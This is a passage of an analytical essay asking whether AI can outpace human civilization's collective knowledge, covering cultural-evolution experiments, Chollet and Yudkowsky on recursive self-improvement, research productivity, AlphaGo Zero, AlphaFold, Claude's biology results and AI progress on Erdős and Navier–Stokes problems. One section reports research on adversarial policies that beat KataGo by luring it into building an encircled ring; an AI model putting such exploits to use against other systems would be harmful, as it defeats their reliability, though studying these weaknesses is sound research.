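Experiments can separate cause from effect, but these ones used simple tasks. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture in animals, humans and machines*, a review, describes early experiments in which Caldwell and Millen had groups of four people build towers from spaghetti and modelling clay, and kept replacing members with newcomers. The towers got taller as newcomers learned from those before them. Muthukrishna and colleagues then compared chains in which each newcomer could learn from one person with chains in which each could learn from five. On harder tasks such as complex knots, people who could learn from five did markedly better. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people and software bots invent virtual objects. Groups made more complex objects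 than any isolated person could in the same time, and large groups with only partial contact between their members did best.

*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the theory. In the experiment, 543 students made paper planes to fly as far as possible, in chains of eight generations. Each student saw the planes of one, two or four people from the previous generation, with equal viewing time per plane. A further group worked alone and built eight planes each. The larger groups started with better planes to copy. But between the first and last generations, average flight distance rose by 1.21 metres in the chains where students saw one person's planes, and hardly changed where they saw those of two people (up 0.22 metres) or four (down 0.23 metres). The people working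 alone improved by 1.38 metres.

Fay and colleagues suspect that four planes were too much to hold in mind. Students in every condition copied good planes more closely than bad ones, but the more planes they saw, the less faithfully they copied. In the earlier experiments, participants could go straight to the most successful model and ignore the rest. The comparison with solitary workers needs some caution, because they had eight attempts and everyone else had one. One person can also make a good paper plane alone, but not a processor, so the experiment doesn't show that civilization is dispensable. It does suggest that adding people doesn't automatically help, because they also have to find the best work and copy it accurately.

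Yudkowsky's main point against Chollet applies again here, because a machine need not share the limits of human brains. People can hold about four items in working memory at once, but software can rank thousands of designs by score and copy the best one exactly.

### Feedback without an explosion

Finally, Chollet argued that civilization is already a self-improving system and that its progress is roughly linear. The software engineer and novelist Ramez Naam had made a similar case in 2010, which Vinding quotes at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Naam's example was Intel, which used teams of people and computers to design its next processors. Faster processors then allowed more detailed simulations and let design software take over more of the engineers' work. In Naam's sense, Intel was a superhuman intelligence that improved itself. But like most large technology companies, it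 grew more slowly in percentage terms as it got bigger.

The example shows that a feedback loop doesn't have to run away. It is weaker evidence about AI because the computers never improved the engineers' brains, a point Yudkowsky also made about Engelbart. A design team made of software would improve with its own product. Revenue is also a poor measure of how good a company's processors are. Dvorsky and Naam debated the argument again in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*. Dvorsky said that nobody was claiming infinite growth, and that the worry was a rapidly growing population of expert systems that surpassed people in many fields. Naam replied that corporations, which he again described as superhuman intelligences, did not seem to have had a fast takeoff.

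In an earlier mathematical version of his argument, *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) imagined a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and a random difficulty between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 points of effort each, and each picks the most valuable remaining discoveries that those points can cover. On average, the first contributed 801 points of value, the second 310 and the third 246. He took this to mean that discovery gets exponentially harder, so that an exponentially growing number of scientists produces only linear progress. The three averages fit an exponential decline poorly, because each researcher would then contribute the same fraction of the previous one's total, whereas here the fraction rises from 39% to 79%.

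He then modelled an AI that rewrites its own code. Its first discovery makes it faster, but each later one adds only a fixed fraction of the gain from the one before, so the total gain approaches a limit, as with the compiler in Yudkowsky's example. The AI's speed depends on that total, so it levels off too. Since each discovery is still worth less than the last, progress slows toward zero. Chollet conceded that growth might look exponential at first, and that an AI with exponentially growing computing power could keep up steady progress.

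The stagnation follows from his assumption that there is a limited amount to discover about intelligence. That may well be true, but we cannot tell from the model whether progress would stop below the level of civilization or far above it.

Whether civilization's progress has been linear depends partly on the measure. Chollet thought physics had advanced about as much in 1900–1950 as in 1950–2000. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science and blamed bureaucracy for the lack of acceleration, but he pointed out that world economic output has grown exponentially. Barak thought science was accelerating, because physicists use computer simulations and engineers use quantum physics to build better computers. Ord reports the economist Michael Kremer's finding that growth rates over the last million years rose roughly in proportion to population. But scientific understanding has no agreed unit,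 and steady exponential growth is linear when measured in doublings.

The more serious part of Chollet's argument is that improving one part of a system usually makes another part the bottleneck. He said this in AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, where he also accepted that people can accelerate any problem-solving process and that recursive self-improvement is real. Yudkowsky expected smart agents to find ways around most bottlenecks, as the economy did when it grew without running out of wheat. He guessed that making AI researchers' brains a thousand times faster, without giving them faster computers, might make progress fifty times faster.

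That guess already includes a large loss to bottlenecks. A simple calculation from it implies that about 2% of the work would still go at the old pace. If 10% did, progress could be at most ten times as fast, however quickly the researchers thought. So the two men disagree largely about how much of the work would stay at the old pace, which neither of them had measured.

### Why each doubling takes more researchers

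*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known measurements of how hard progress has become. The paper treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by how much growth each of them produces. It estimates that keeping chip density doubling at the pace of Moore's law came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If the increase was steady, the number needed doubled about every ten years. The paper found falling research productivity in every area it studied, across industries, products and firms. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund extends the finding beyond the United States.

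Whether research has become harder depends on how its output is measured. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why the benchmark should be a constant percentage gain per unit of effort. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip from a thousand adds a thousand, while doubling it from a million adds a million. Measured by transistors added, researchers have become much more productive. The figures also don't settle the earlier dispute over whether the easy discoveries ran out or research became badly organized.

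The research workforce of the early 1970s, working at the later, lower productivity, would need about 36 years to double chip density, which used to take two. The finding suggests that an AI system doing a fixed amount of research would slow down in the same way. Even a constant rate of progress would require research effort to keep growing.

But the same finding suggests that millions of additional researchers could accomplish a lot. Chip density kept doubling because the industry kept adding people, and in an earlier version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues (2017) attribute exponential growth in general to such increases in effort. Educating 18 times as many engineers takes decades, but a company that has trained an AI capable of the work can copy it onto every suitable computer it can afford.

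Ord sets out the economics with a model by Charles Jones. If *A* is the level of technology and *L* the number of researchers, then

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^λ*A*^(1−β)

where *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower the more researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above 0, and it is higher the faster ideas get harder to find. Suppose β is 0.5. Once technology is four times as good, the same researchers produce only half the percentage growth. Restoring the old rate takes twice as many of them if λ is 1, and four times as many if λ is 0.5.

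In research on AI software, improvements can supply the extra researchers. If AI programs become four times as efficient, the same computers can run four times as many of them. That would be enough to keep growth at its old rate if λ is 0.5, and more than enough if λ is 1. Whether the actual returns to research are that high has to be measured. The loop is less direct outside software, since a better drug doesn't increase the number of researchers looking for the next one.

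Chollet observed that as knowledge expands, scientists train for longer and work in narrower fields, which is one cause of falling productivity. Yudkowsky replied that every human has to start from scratch, whereas knowledge can be copied between programs. This cause might therefore matter less for machines, but copying wouldn't make the remaining discoveries any easier.

### Joining civilization or forming another

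If Chollet is right that ability is mostly collective, an AI would need a culture and a set of tools to achieve much, but the other members of that culture wouldn't necessarily have to be human. Much of what civilization knows is in books, papers and computer code, and AI companies already train their models on them. A system that has learned from all this owes its abilities to people, but it may not need them to keep contributing, just as a modern engineer relies on Newton's work without needing anything new from him.

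In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) described how such a second collective might arise. He agreed with Naam that a sudden takeoff was unlikely. If an AI tried 1,000 improvements one at a time and each took 12 hours to train and test, a single round would last 1.4 years. But if the first human-level AI needs 10,000 computers and computing power doubles every 18 months, it will need about 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty. By then, he argued, there could be a civilization of copies, all thinking faster than people. His schedule assumes that Moore's law continues, which Bloom and colleagues say takes ever more researchers. On the other hand, companies today run many copies of a model as soon as they have trained it.

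A collective of AI systems would still need chips, electricity and laboratories. Vinding argues that even if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on software, they would soon be limited by hardware and energy, and improving those means improving the whole economy. He notes elsewhere that many machines and power plants already run at 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency physically possible, so their efficiency can't double more than a couple of times. Yudkowsky thought that designing proteins at will might free an AI from most of its dependence on the human economy, as he had earlier said of nanotechnology. Until something like that happens, AI systems could do all of the research themselves and still need people for factories and power.

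The outcome also depends on what people choose to build. The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research holds that superintelligence is collective and has existed for thousands of years, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025). He thinks picturing it as an autonomous machine leads engineers to build worse AI systems. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue, in Meyer's summary in *The Intelligence Explosion*, that every earlier intelligence explosion was social. A population of AI copies could be social too, but it might lack variety. A million copies of one model that instantly share everything might all pursue the same idea. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, large groups did best when their members were only partly in contact.

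## Go and protein structure, two fields where a machine passed the experts

In the board game Go and in predicting protein structures, programs have surpassed what generations of specialists had built up together. Chollet instead expected an AI with a better brain to become one more contributor to civilization.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the game has about 10^170 legal positions and a player has roughly 250 moves to choose from, so no computer can check every continuation. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned from 30 million positions in games between strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. DeepMind gave its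 successor, AlphaGo Zero, only the rules and no human games, according to The Morning Paper's *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017).

### How AlphaGo Zero trained itself

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, which takes a position *s* and produces two outputs:

*f*_θ(*s*) = (**p**, *v*)

Here **p** is a probability for each legal move, *v* is an estimate of who will win, and θ stands for the network's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights start out random, so the first games are little better than random play.

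Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not examined yet, which the network then evaluates. The simulations favour moves that the network rates highly, that have turned out well so far, or that have seldom been tried. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of only 5%, but the lines that begin with it keep turning out well, so 1,000 of the 1,600 simulations start with it. By looking ahead, the search has corrected the network's first estimate of 5% to 62.5%, the move's share of the simulations.

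The program plays both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then changes the weights so as to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

where *π* is each move's share of the simulations. The first term is small when the network predicted the winner, and the second when its probabilities match the shares that the search arrived at. The last one discourages very large weights. A network with better weights makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network something better to imitate. A new network took over the job of generating games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the best one so far.

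After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). After three days it beat that version 100 games to 0, as Axios reported in *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). By then it had played 4.9 million games against itself, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. DeepMind also trained a larger network for 40 days. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had earlier won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

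The feedback is real, since better play produces better training data, which in turn produces better play. But the loop changes only the network's weights. DeepMind's researchers chose the network's design, the search procedure and the formula above, and none of these changed during training. In Yudkowsky's terms, the product improved while the process that improved it stayed fixed. The gains also shrank as training went on.

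People made the later changes to the method. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi and dropped the test match between old and new networks, and how MuZero then learned to play without being given the rules. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026), Liu and Wang removed the search from training. Their program reached about AlphaGo's level after five months on seven graphics processors. AlphaGo Zero could not have proposed any of these changes, because it could only choose moves on a Go board.

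### More than a win over one champion

Lee was only one player, but like Kasparov he had learned from generations of others, so a program that consistently beats such professionals is also beating much of the Go tradition. In May 2017 AlphaGo also beat five leading Chinese professionals who played as a team and discussed their moves.

AlphaGo Zero provides better evidence because DeepMind could test the effect of human games separately from the program's design. Its researchers trained a second network of the same design on human games. That network started out stronger and always predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught one was beating it within a day. Learning from human games had become a handicap, at least for a program that could generate millions of its own.

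AlphaGo Zero also found much of traditional Go knowledge by itself. *Learning to Play* reports that it discovered the standard corner sequences (joseki), from beginners' patterns to advanced ones, and favoured different sequences at different stages of training. It then found strategies outside traditional knowledge. However, it learned the ladder, a simple chasing capture that human beginners learn in their first lessons, surprisingly late.

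In Go, the result comes close to meeting the expert-group test, because the program took days to surpass what a great many people had worked out over a far longer time. Go players were never a coordinated research team with a deadline, and they might have progressed faster as one, but it is hard to argue that better organization alone would have closed a gap of 100 games to 0.

### Human play after 2016

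Professionals soon began to study with the machines. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, comparing each with the move a superhuman program would have made. The professionals' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Moves that nobody had played before in the same situation also became more common and were more often good. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged people to break with tradition, though a comparison over time can't rule out every other cause.

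In a separate study of nearly 750,000 moves, researchers in Albany and Seoul also found that professionals made better decisions when they followed AI-suggested strategies (University at Albany, *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*). Human play therefore improved along with the machines, as one would expect under a moving standard, but it did not catch up. In an ordinary game, a professional who overruled a top program would probably do more harm than good.

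Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat KataGo, a freely available program that plays far better than any human in ordinary games. The opponents were not good at Go, but they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Their most effective trick was to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of their groups, and then to surround the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save the stones.

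The trick also worked on other superhuman programs, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a top program. KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, but Wang and colleagues found that the weakness remained. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against newly trained attackers. The attackers won 91% of games against a version of KataGo that had practised on hand-made examples, 81% against a version that had gone through nine rounds of attack and retraining, and 78% against a program with a different type of neural network.

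Self-play had given the programs very little practice against opponents who play badly in just this way. So a program can surpass all human knowledge of how to play Go well and still lose to an informed amateur. People can also still contribute a little to Go, since someone who knows about the rings could help the program avoid losing this way. But people found the weakness by designing another learning program to look for it, not by thinking about Go.

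### AlphaFold and the laboratories

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in a laboratory, for example by passing X-rays through a crystal of the protein, can take months or years. AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids.

Research groups have competed at this task since 1994 in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP. Every two years, the organizers collect structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, and give the competitors only the sequences. They score each prediction from 0 to 100 by averaging the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom. If 70% are within 1 ångström, 90% within 2 and all of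 them within 4, the score is 90, which the organizers consider roughly as good as a laboratory result.

In 2020 the second version of AlphaFold predicted protein structures more accurately than all the other entrants. About a hundred groups took part, and they could use everything the field had published in half a century. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 overall and 87 in the hardest category. Its median error along the backbone of the chain was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry.

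CASP scores predictions by how closely they match laboratory results, so it could not have shown that AlphaFold was better than the laboratories. AlphaFold is mainly faster and cheaper. In 2022, DeepMind and its partners released more than 200 million predicted structures, while laboratories had determined fewer than 200,000 in about fifty years. Some predictions were useful because experiments had stalled. The biologist Andrei Lupas and his group had spent ten years trying to interpret their X-ray data on one protein, and AlphaFold's prediction allowed them to do it in half an hour.

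AlphaFold depended on laboratories much more than AlphaGo Zero depended on human players. Its training set was the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971 that held about 170,000 structures when AlphaFold was trained. Scripps News, in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, attributes AlphaFold's strength to this narrow, specialized data, which people collected over decades. AlphaFold also compares a protein with related proteins in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein.

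DeepMind used a little self-training. A first version of the network predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences, and the researchers added the most confident predictions to the training data for a second round. This made the final system more accurate, but it is a much weaker method than self-play, because a confident prediction may be wrong and can only be checked by experiment, while the rules of Go settle who won each game.

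### From structures to drugs

Knowing a protein's structure helps chemists look for a molecule that attaches to the protein and changes what it does. In 2023 a team led by the company Insilico Medicine used an AlphaFold prediction to search for a drug against a protein involved in liver cancer. The team found a first molecule that bound to the protein after 30 days of work and only seven compounds made.

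By 2026 general-purpose AI models could do some of this work too. In August, Anthropic reported in *Claude accelerates protein design* that its Claude models had designed small proteins to attach to 15 targets, with minimal human involvement after the first prompt. Overall, more than 20% of the designs worked, but the success rate ranged from 90% for some targets to zero for others. Anthropic expected expert protein designers to get even better results by guiding the model.

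Pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that, in most cases, the AI had a better success rate and a stronger best design than the protein designers who had entered the same six contests earlier. The AI had access to the human entries in four of the contests, but was told not to start from existing designs.

The later stages of drug development have changed much less. Anthropic itself points out that proteins of this kind are not a standard type of drug, and that finding one that attaches strongly is only the first step. Researchers then have to test a candidate in cells, animals and people. About nine in ten candidates that enter human trials fail, mostly because they don't work well enough or are too toxic. Knowing a structure does little to help researchers predict either problem. If finding a molecule took three years of a twelve-year project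 and AI reduced this to a day, the project would still take nine years. AI could save more time if it picked candidates that were less likely to fail, but companies would need years of trials to know whether it did.

### An enzyme system and a dispute over credit

Anthropic made a larger claim on 23 September 2026, when it announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Researchers first noticed it as an odd repeating pattern in DNA.

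Anthropic's scientists told Claude to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, they found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and narrowed them down to 20 candidates, work that would take an expert weeks or months. In one group of viruses that infect bacteria, an agent found an enzyme gene next to a row of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long, and a gene for an unknown protein. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search software would miss this pattern because people have to tell it in advance which features to look for.

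The finding was narrower than the announcement might suggest. The Indian Express notes in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, so the claimed discovery was the wider system around it. Human scientists did all the experiments. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and other scientists had not reviewed the results. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called them preliminary and said a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

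Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work described essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that his group had studied the system for four years and shared its material with Claude, and also reported a denial from Anthropic. Mestre told CNN, in the interview that Scripps News carried, that he was not accusing the company of deliberately taking his work and could not show that it had. He thought that either his material had reached the model in training or, more plausibly, the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

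The dispute matters for comparing AI with human civilization. If the model learned of the pattern from Mestre's drafts, it retrieved a human discovery. If it didn't, two groups found the same thing independently, as often happens in science, and the AI took hours to do a part of the work that takes people much longer. Outsiders can't tell which is true without knowing what the model was trained on. Even on Anthropic's account, people chose the enzyme family, built the system and did the laboratory work. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists.

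Credit was again hard to assign for Anthropic's next result. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) describes how Claude was used to search 15 billion proteins for relatives of the one that forms vaults, hollow barrel-shaped particles whose purpose in our cells is unknown. Scientists put candidate genes into bacteria. Fifteen of the genes yielded protein that could be purified, and seven of those proteins formed vault-like particles. The biochemist Edward Marcotte found the search result unsurprising given earlier research and thought the experiments were the real advance. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and now advises the project, found it hard to say how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to Anthropic's money.

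### What a machine needs in order to pass a field

Go is an almost ideal game for a machine to learn. A program can play a complete game with very little computation, the rules determine the winner beyond dispute, and facts about the physical world don't affect the outcome. AlphaGo Zero could therefore learn from as many games as its computers could run.

Unlike Go, protein structure gave AlphaFold no fast simulator to practise on, because calculating from physics how a chain folds takes too long for most proteins. AlphaFold learned instead from a large archive of structures, and the CASP competition provided a clear score. Laboratories had spent decades measuring those structures, so by 2020 the field needed few new measurements. Mathematics should be closer to Go, because a computer can check a formal proof.

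So a machine is most likely to surpass the experts across a whole field if it can easily test its attempts in a simulator, if a clear score measures how well it did, and if it needs little new physical data. A large archive of existing data can partly replace the simulator. In the search for new enzyme systems, there was an archive but no score for how interesting a finding was, and someone will have to do experiments to find out what the repeats are for. In drug development, no simulator of the human body can replace a trial, which can take years.

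A Go program that was often wrong would lose its games, but researchers in a field without such a reliable score may not notice that a machine has failed. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (2025) describes a paper in *Nature Communications* that used AI to predict what enzymes do. The paper attracted 22,000 views and ranked in the top 5% of research for public attention. Other scientists later found hundreds of errors in the predictions, but their paper, which they posted without journal publication, received only a fraction of the attention.

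### The world outside the game

Most of the economy looks more like drug development than like Go. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will therefore transform the world at about the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies. They still expect a large effect, since they count electricity and the internet as "normal" too.

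Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the spread of those products through society, each of which has its own timescale. A model may pass a medical exam years before anyone builds a reliable product for hospitals, and hospitals then have to change their routines, satisfy regulators and decide who is liable for mistakes. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rebuild the factories around the new source of power. In consequential and safety-critical fields, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag behind technical ability by decades. They also distrust benchmarks, which measure progress in methods but are a poor guide to usefulness. On this view, Go was a misleading example because it has no customers, regulators or physical side effects, and winning is the whole task.

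This is a strong argument about how quickly AI will change the economy, but a weaker one that AI will not pass civilization in ability, because a system could work out better treatments than all the world's doctors while hospitals were still deciding whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the system would have to learn from real patients to become that good, which it can't do until hospitals use it. This seems largely right for medicine.

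The blogger Scott Alexander disputed the claim about slow adoption in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that individuals were already using AI at work without waiting for their institutions. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply by oliviahelens, makes many of the same points with newer evidence. But individuals can use AI quickly even while institutions change slowly. A doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion, for example, without any change to how the hospital is organized.

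The better reply is that an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day it finishes training it, without waiting for the rest of the economy. Much of that research is writing code and running tests on computers, often with a numerical score, though the tests can require a lot of computing power. If AI improves quickly through this research, hospitals and factories may be slow to adopt each model and still end up with one far more capable than Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

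The set of fields with good conditions can also change. Before AlphaFold, finding a protein's structure usually required laboratory work, but now a computer can often predict it well enough in minutes. Computers might also replace other kinds of experiment, but AlphaFold depended on the Protein Data Bank, which took half a century to fill. Nobody has a comparable archive of what candidate drugs do in the human body, and each new entry would require giving a drug to people and waiting for the results.

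## Open mathematical problems as a test against the whole field

Software can check results in mathematics, as it can in Go. Mathematics also has public lists of problems that nobody has solved, which make it possible to compare an AI system with the whole field.

Most mathematical tests of AI are exams whose answers somebody already knows. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, an exam from the research organization Epoch AI, contains problems at the level of professional research. By the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, AI systems were solving problems designed so that only top experts could solve them. But even a perfect score on such an exam would only show that a system can do what one person or another has done before. The system might beat every individual expert, since few of them know all the fields covered, and still add nothing to mathematics.

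An open problem is one that the whole field has not solved, even with all its books and computers, so an AI system that solves one provides one point of comparison with civilization. The comparison favors the AI, because humans score zero by definition on any list of unsolved problems. A system that solves 3% of the list is ahead of humanity on that list, though humanity may be far ahead on things the list leaves out. How much the 3% means depends on how hard people had tried to solve those problems and on what else the system attempted.

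### Sixty-eight problems from Erdős

The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. When Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) appeared in September, the site had 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. Bloom had earlier criticized the use of his site to measure AI progress. Many of the problems AI had solved were obscure, and people had forgotten them until the site made them popular. The solutions were often simple modifications of well-known techniques.

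Some problems thought to be open had already been solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that its GPT-5 model had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had instead found solutions in published papers that Bloom didn't know about.

For Epoch AI, Bloom picked 68 open conjectures that he considered especially difficult and interesting. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, and most had received a lot of attention over the past few decades. In the test that Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the AI must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, whose checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. The AI gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet access, only an offline collection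 of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A separate program checks that the AI has proved exactly the given statement without adding assumptions.

Of the five models tested, only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any of the 68 conjectures. It solved two, or 3%, at about $10,000 per solution, including failures. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, which do not count toward the official score. Astra solved five conjectures across all attempts.

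| Problem | Subject | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Infinite networks that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
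| 571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. The five solutions cost a total of more than $220,000 in computing, about eleven times as much as the official run.

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number, *N*, is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Mathematicians had found sets where *N* was about 0.22 times 2^*n*. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that *N* can be as small a fraction of 2^*n* as one likes if *n* is large enough.

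Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is about networks of *n* points. A tree is a connected network without loops. The conjecture states that a network with more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 links contains every tree on *k* points, provided *n* is at least *k*. If *k* is 3, the only tree is two links that share a point, and it is easy to see that more than *n*/2 links can't all avoid one another. Astra's general proof counts one quantity in two ways. Put the points in some order and count how many of the later ones have a link to the first. Over all possible orders, a network with *m* links gives a total of exactly 2*m*(*n* − 1)!. If some tree on *k* points is missing from the network, an inductive argument shows that the total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!. Therefore

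2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!

which simplifies to *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2. So a network with more links than that must contain the tree.

Adamczewski and Bloom call this proof surprisingly short and elegant. Mathematicians had already proved many special cases, so neglect can't explain why nobody had found it. Apparently the field can miss a short argument for sixty years while working on the problem, and a machine can find such arguments. The proof of problem 571, which Bloom considers the most difficult of the five, may be of a different kind, but specialists still have to work out how it relates to earlier research.

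The test probably understates what the models can do, since an AI that finds a correct argument may still fail to write it in Lean. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved another famous Erdős conjecture, on unit distances, with an 18-page proof. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, a quarter of the list in about two months. Many of the solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The count isn't comparable with the official 3%, because it includes solutions found by anyone, by any means and at any cost, as well as the two from the official run. Still, it suggests that the official score soon became a poor guide to what the best unreleased model could do.

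### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly must keep moving smoothly under these equations, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

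OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, that an internal system had found such a breakdown. In it, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The official problem accepts this kind of breakdown, but the result leaves open whether one can occur without an outside force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* judged the published result narrower than the company's first announcement. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

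About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof and completed it 88 hours after the project started. Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean. OpenAI's researchers steered the work. They assigned different versions of the problem to different groups and passed useful findings between them. When they noticed that one group had solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, they moved agents to Navier–Stokes. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

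The approach came from two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they had combined infinitely many well-behaved flows, in layers, into one that breaks down, but the combined outside force was no longer smooth. OpenAI's agents apparently overcame this difficulty. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

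Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using AI on closely related problems, and a rumour about their work had prompted OpenAI's attempt. Buckmaster seemed to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from work he had done with its models. OpenAI denied that it had seen that work or used specific user data, but it could not rule out that anonymized data from the two men's use of its products had helped improve the models.

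It is hard to say how far ahead of the field this puts the agents. In less than four days, they did something no mathematician had done. But a small group of people had recently found the right approach to the problem, and nobody knows how long that group would have needed for the last step. If it would have taken them two years, the agents were two years ahead on this problem, even though the problem was nine decades old.

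A similar question arose over ten results OpenAI had announced in August. The company said the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The missing citations make the machine's own contribution look larger than it was, but they don't make the proofs less correct. Mathematicians also combine known ideas, and a new combination can be a real advance.

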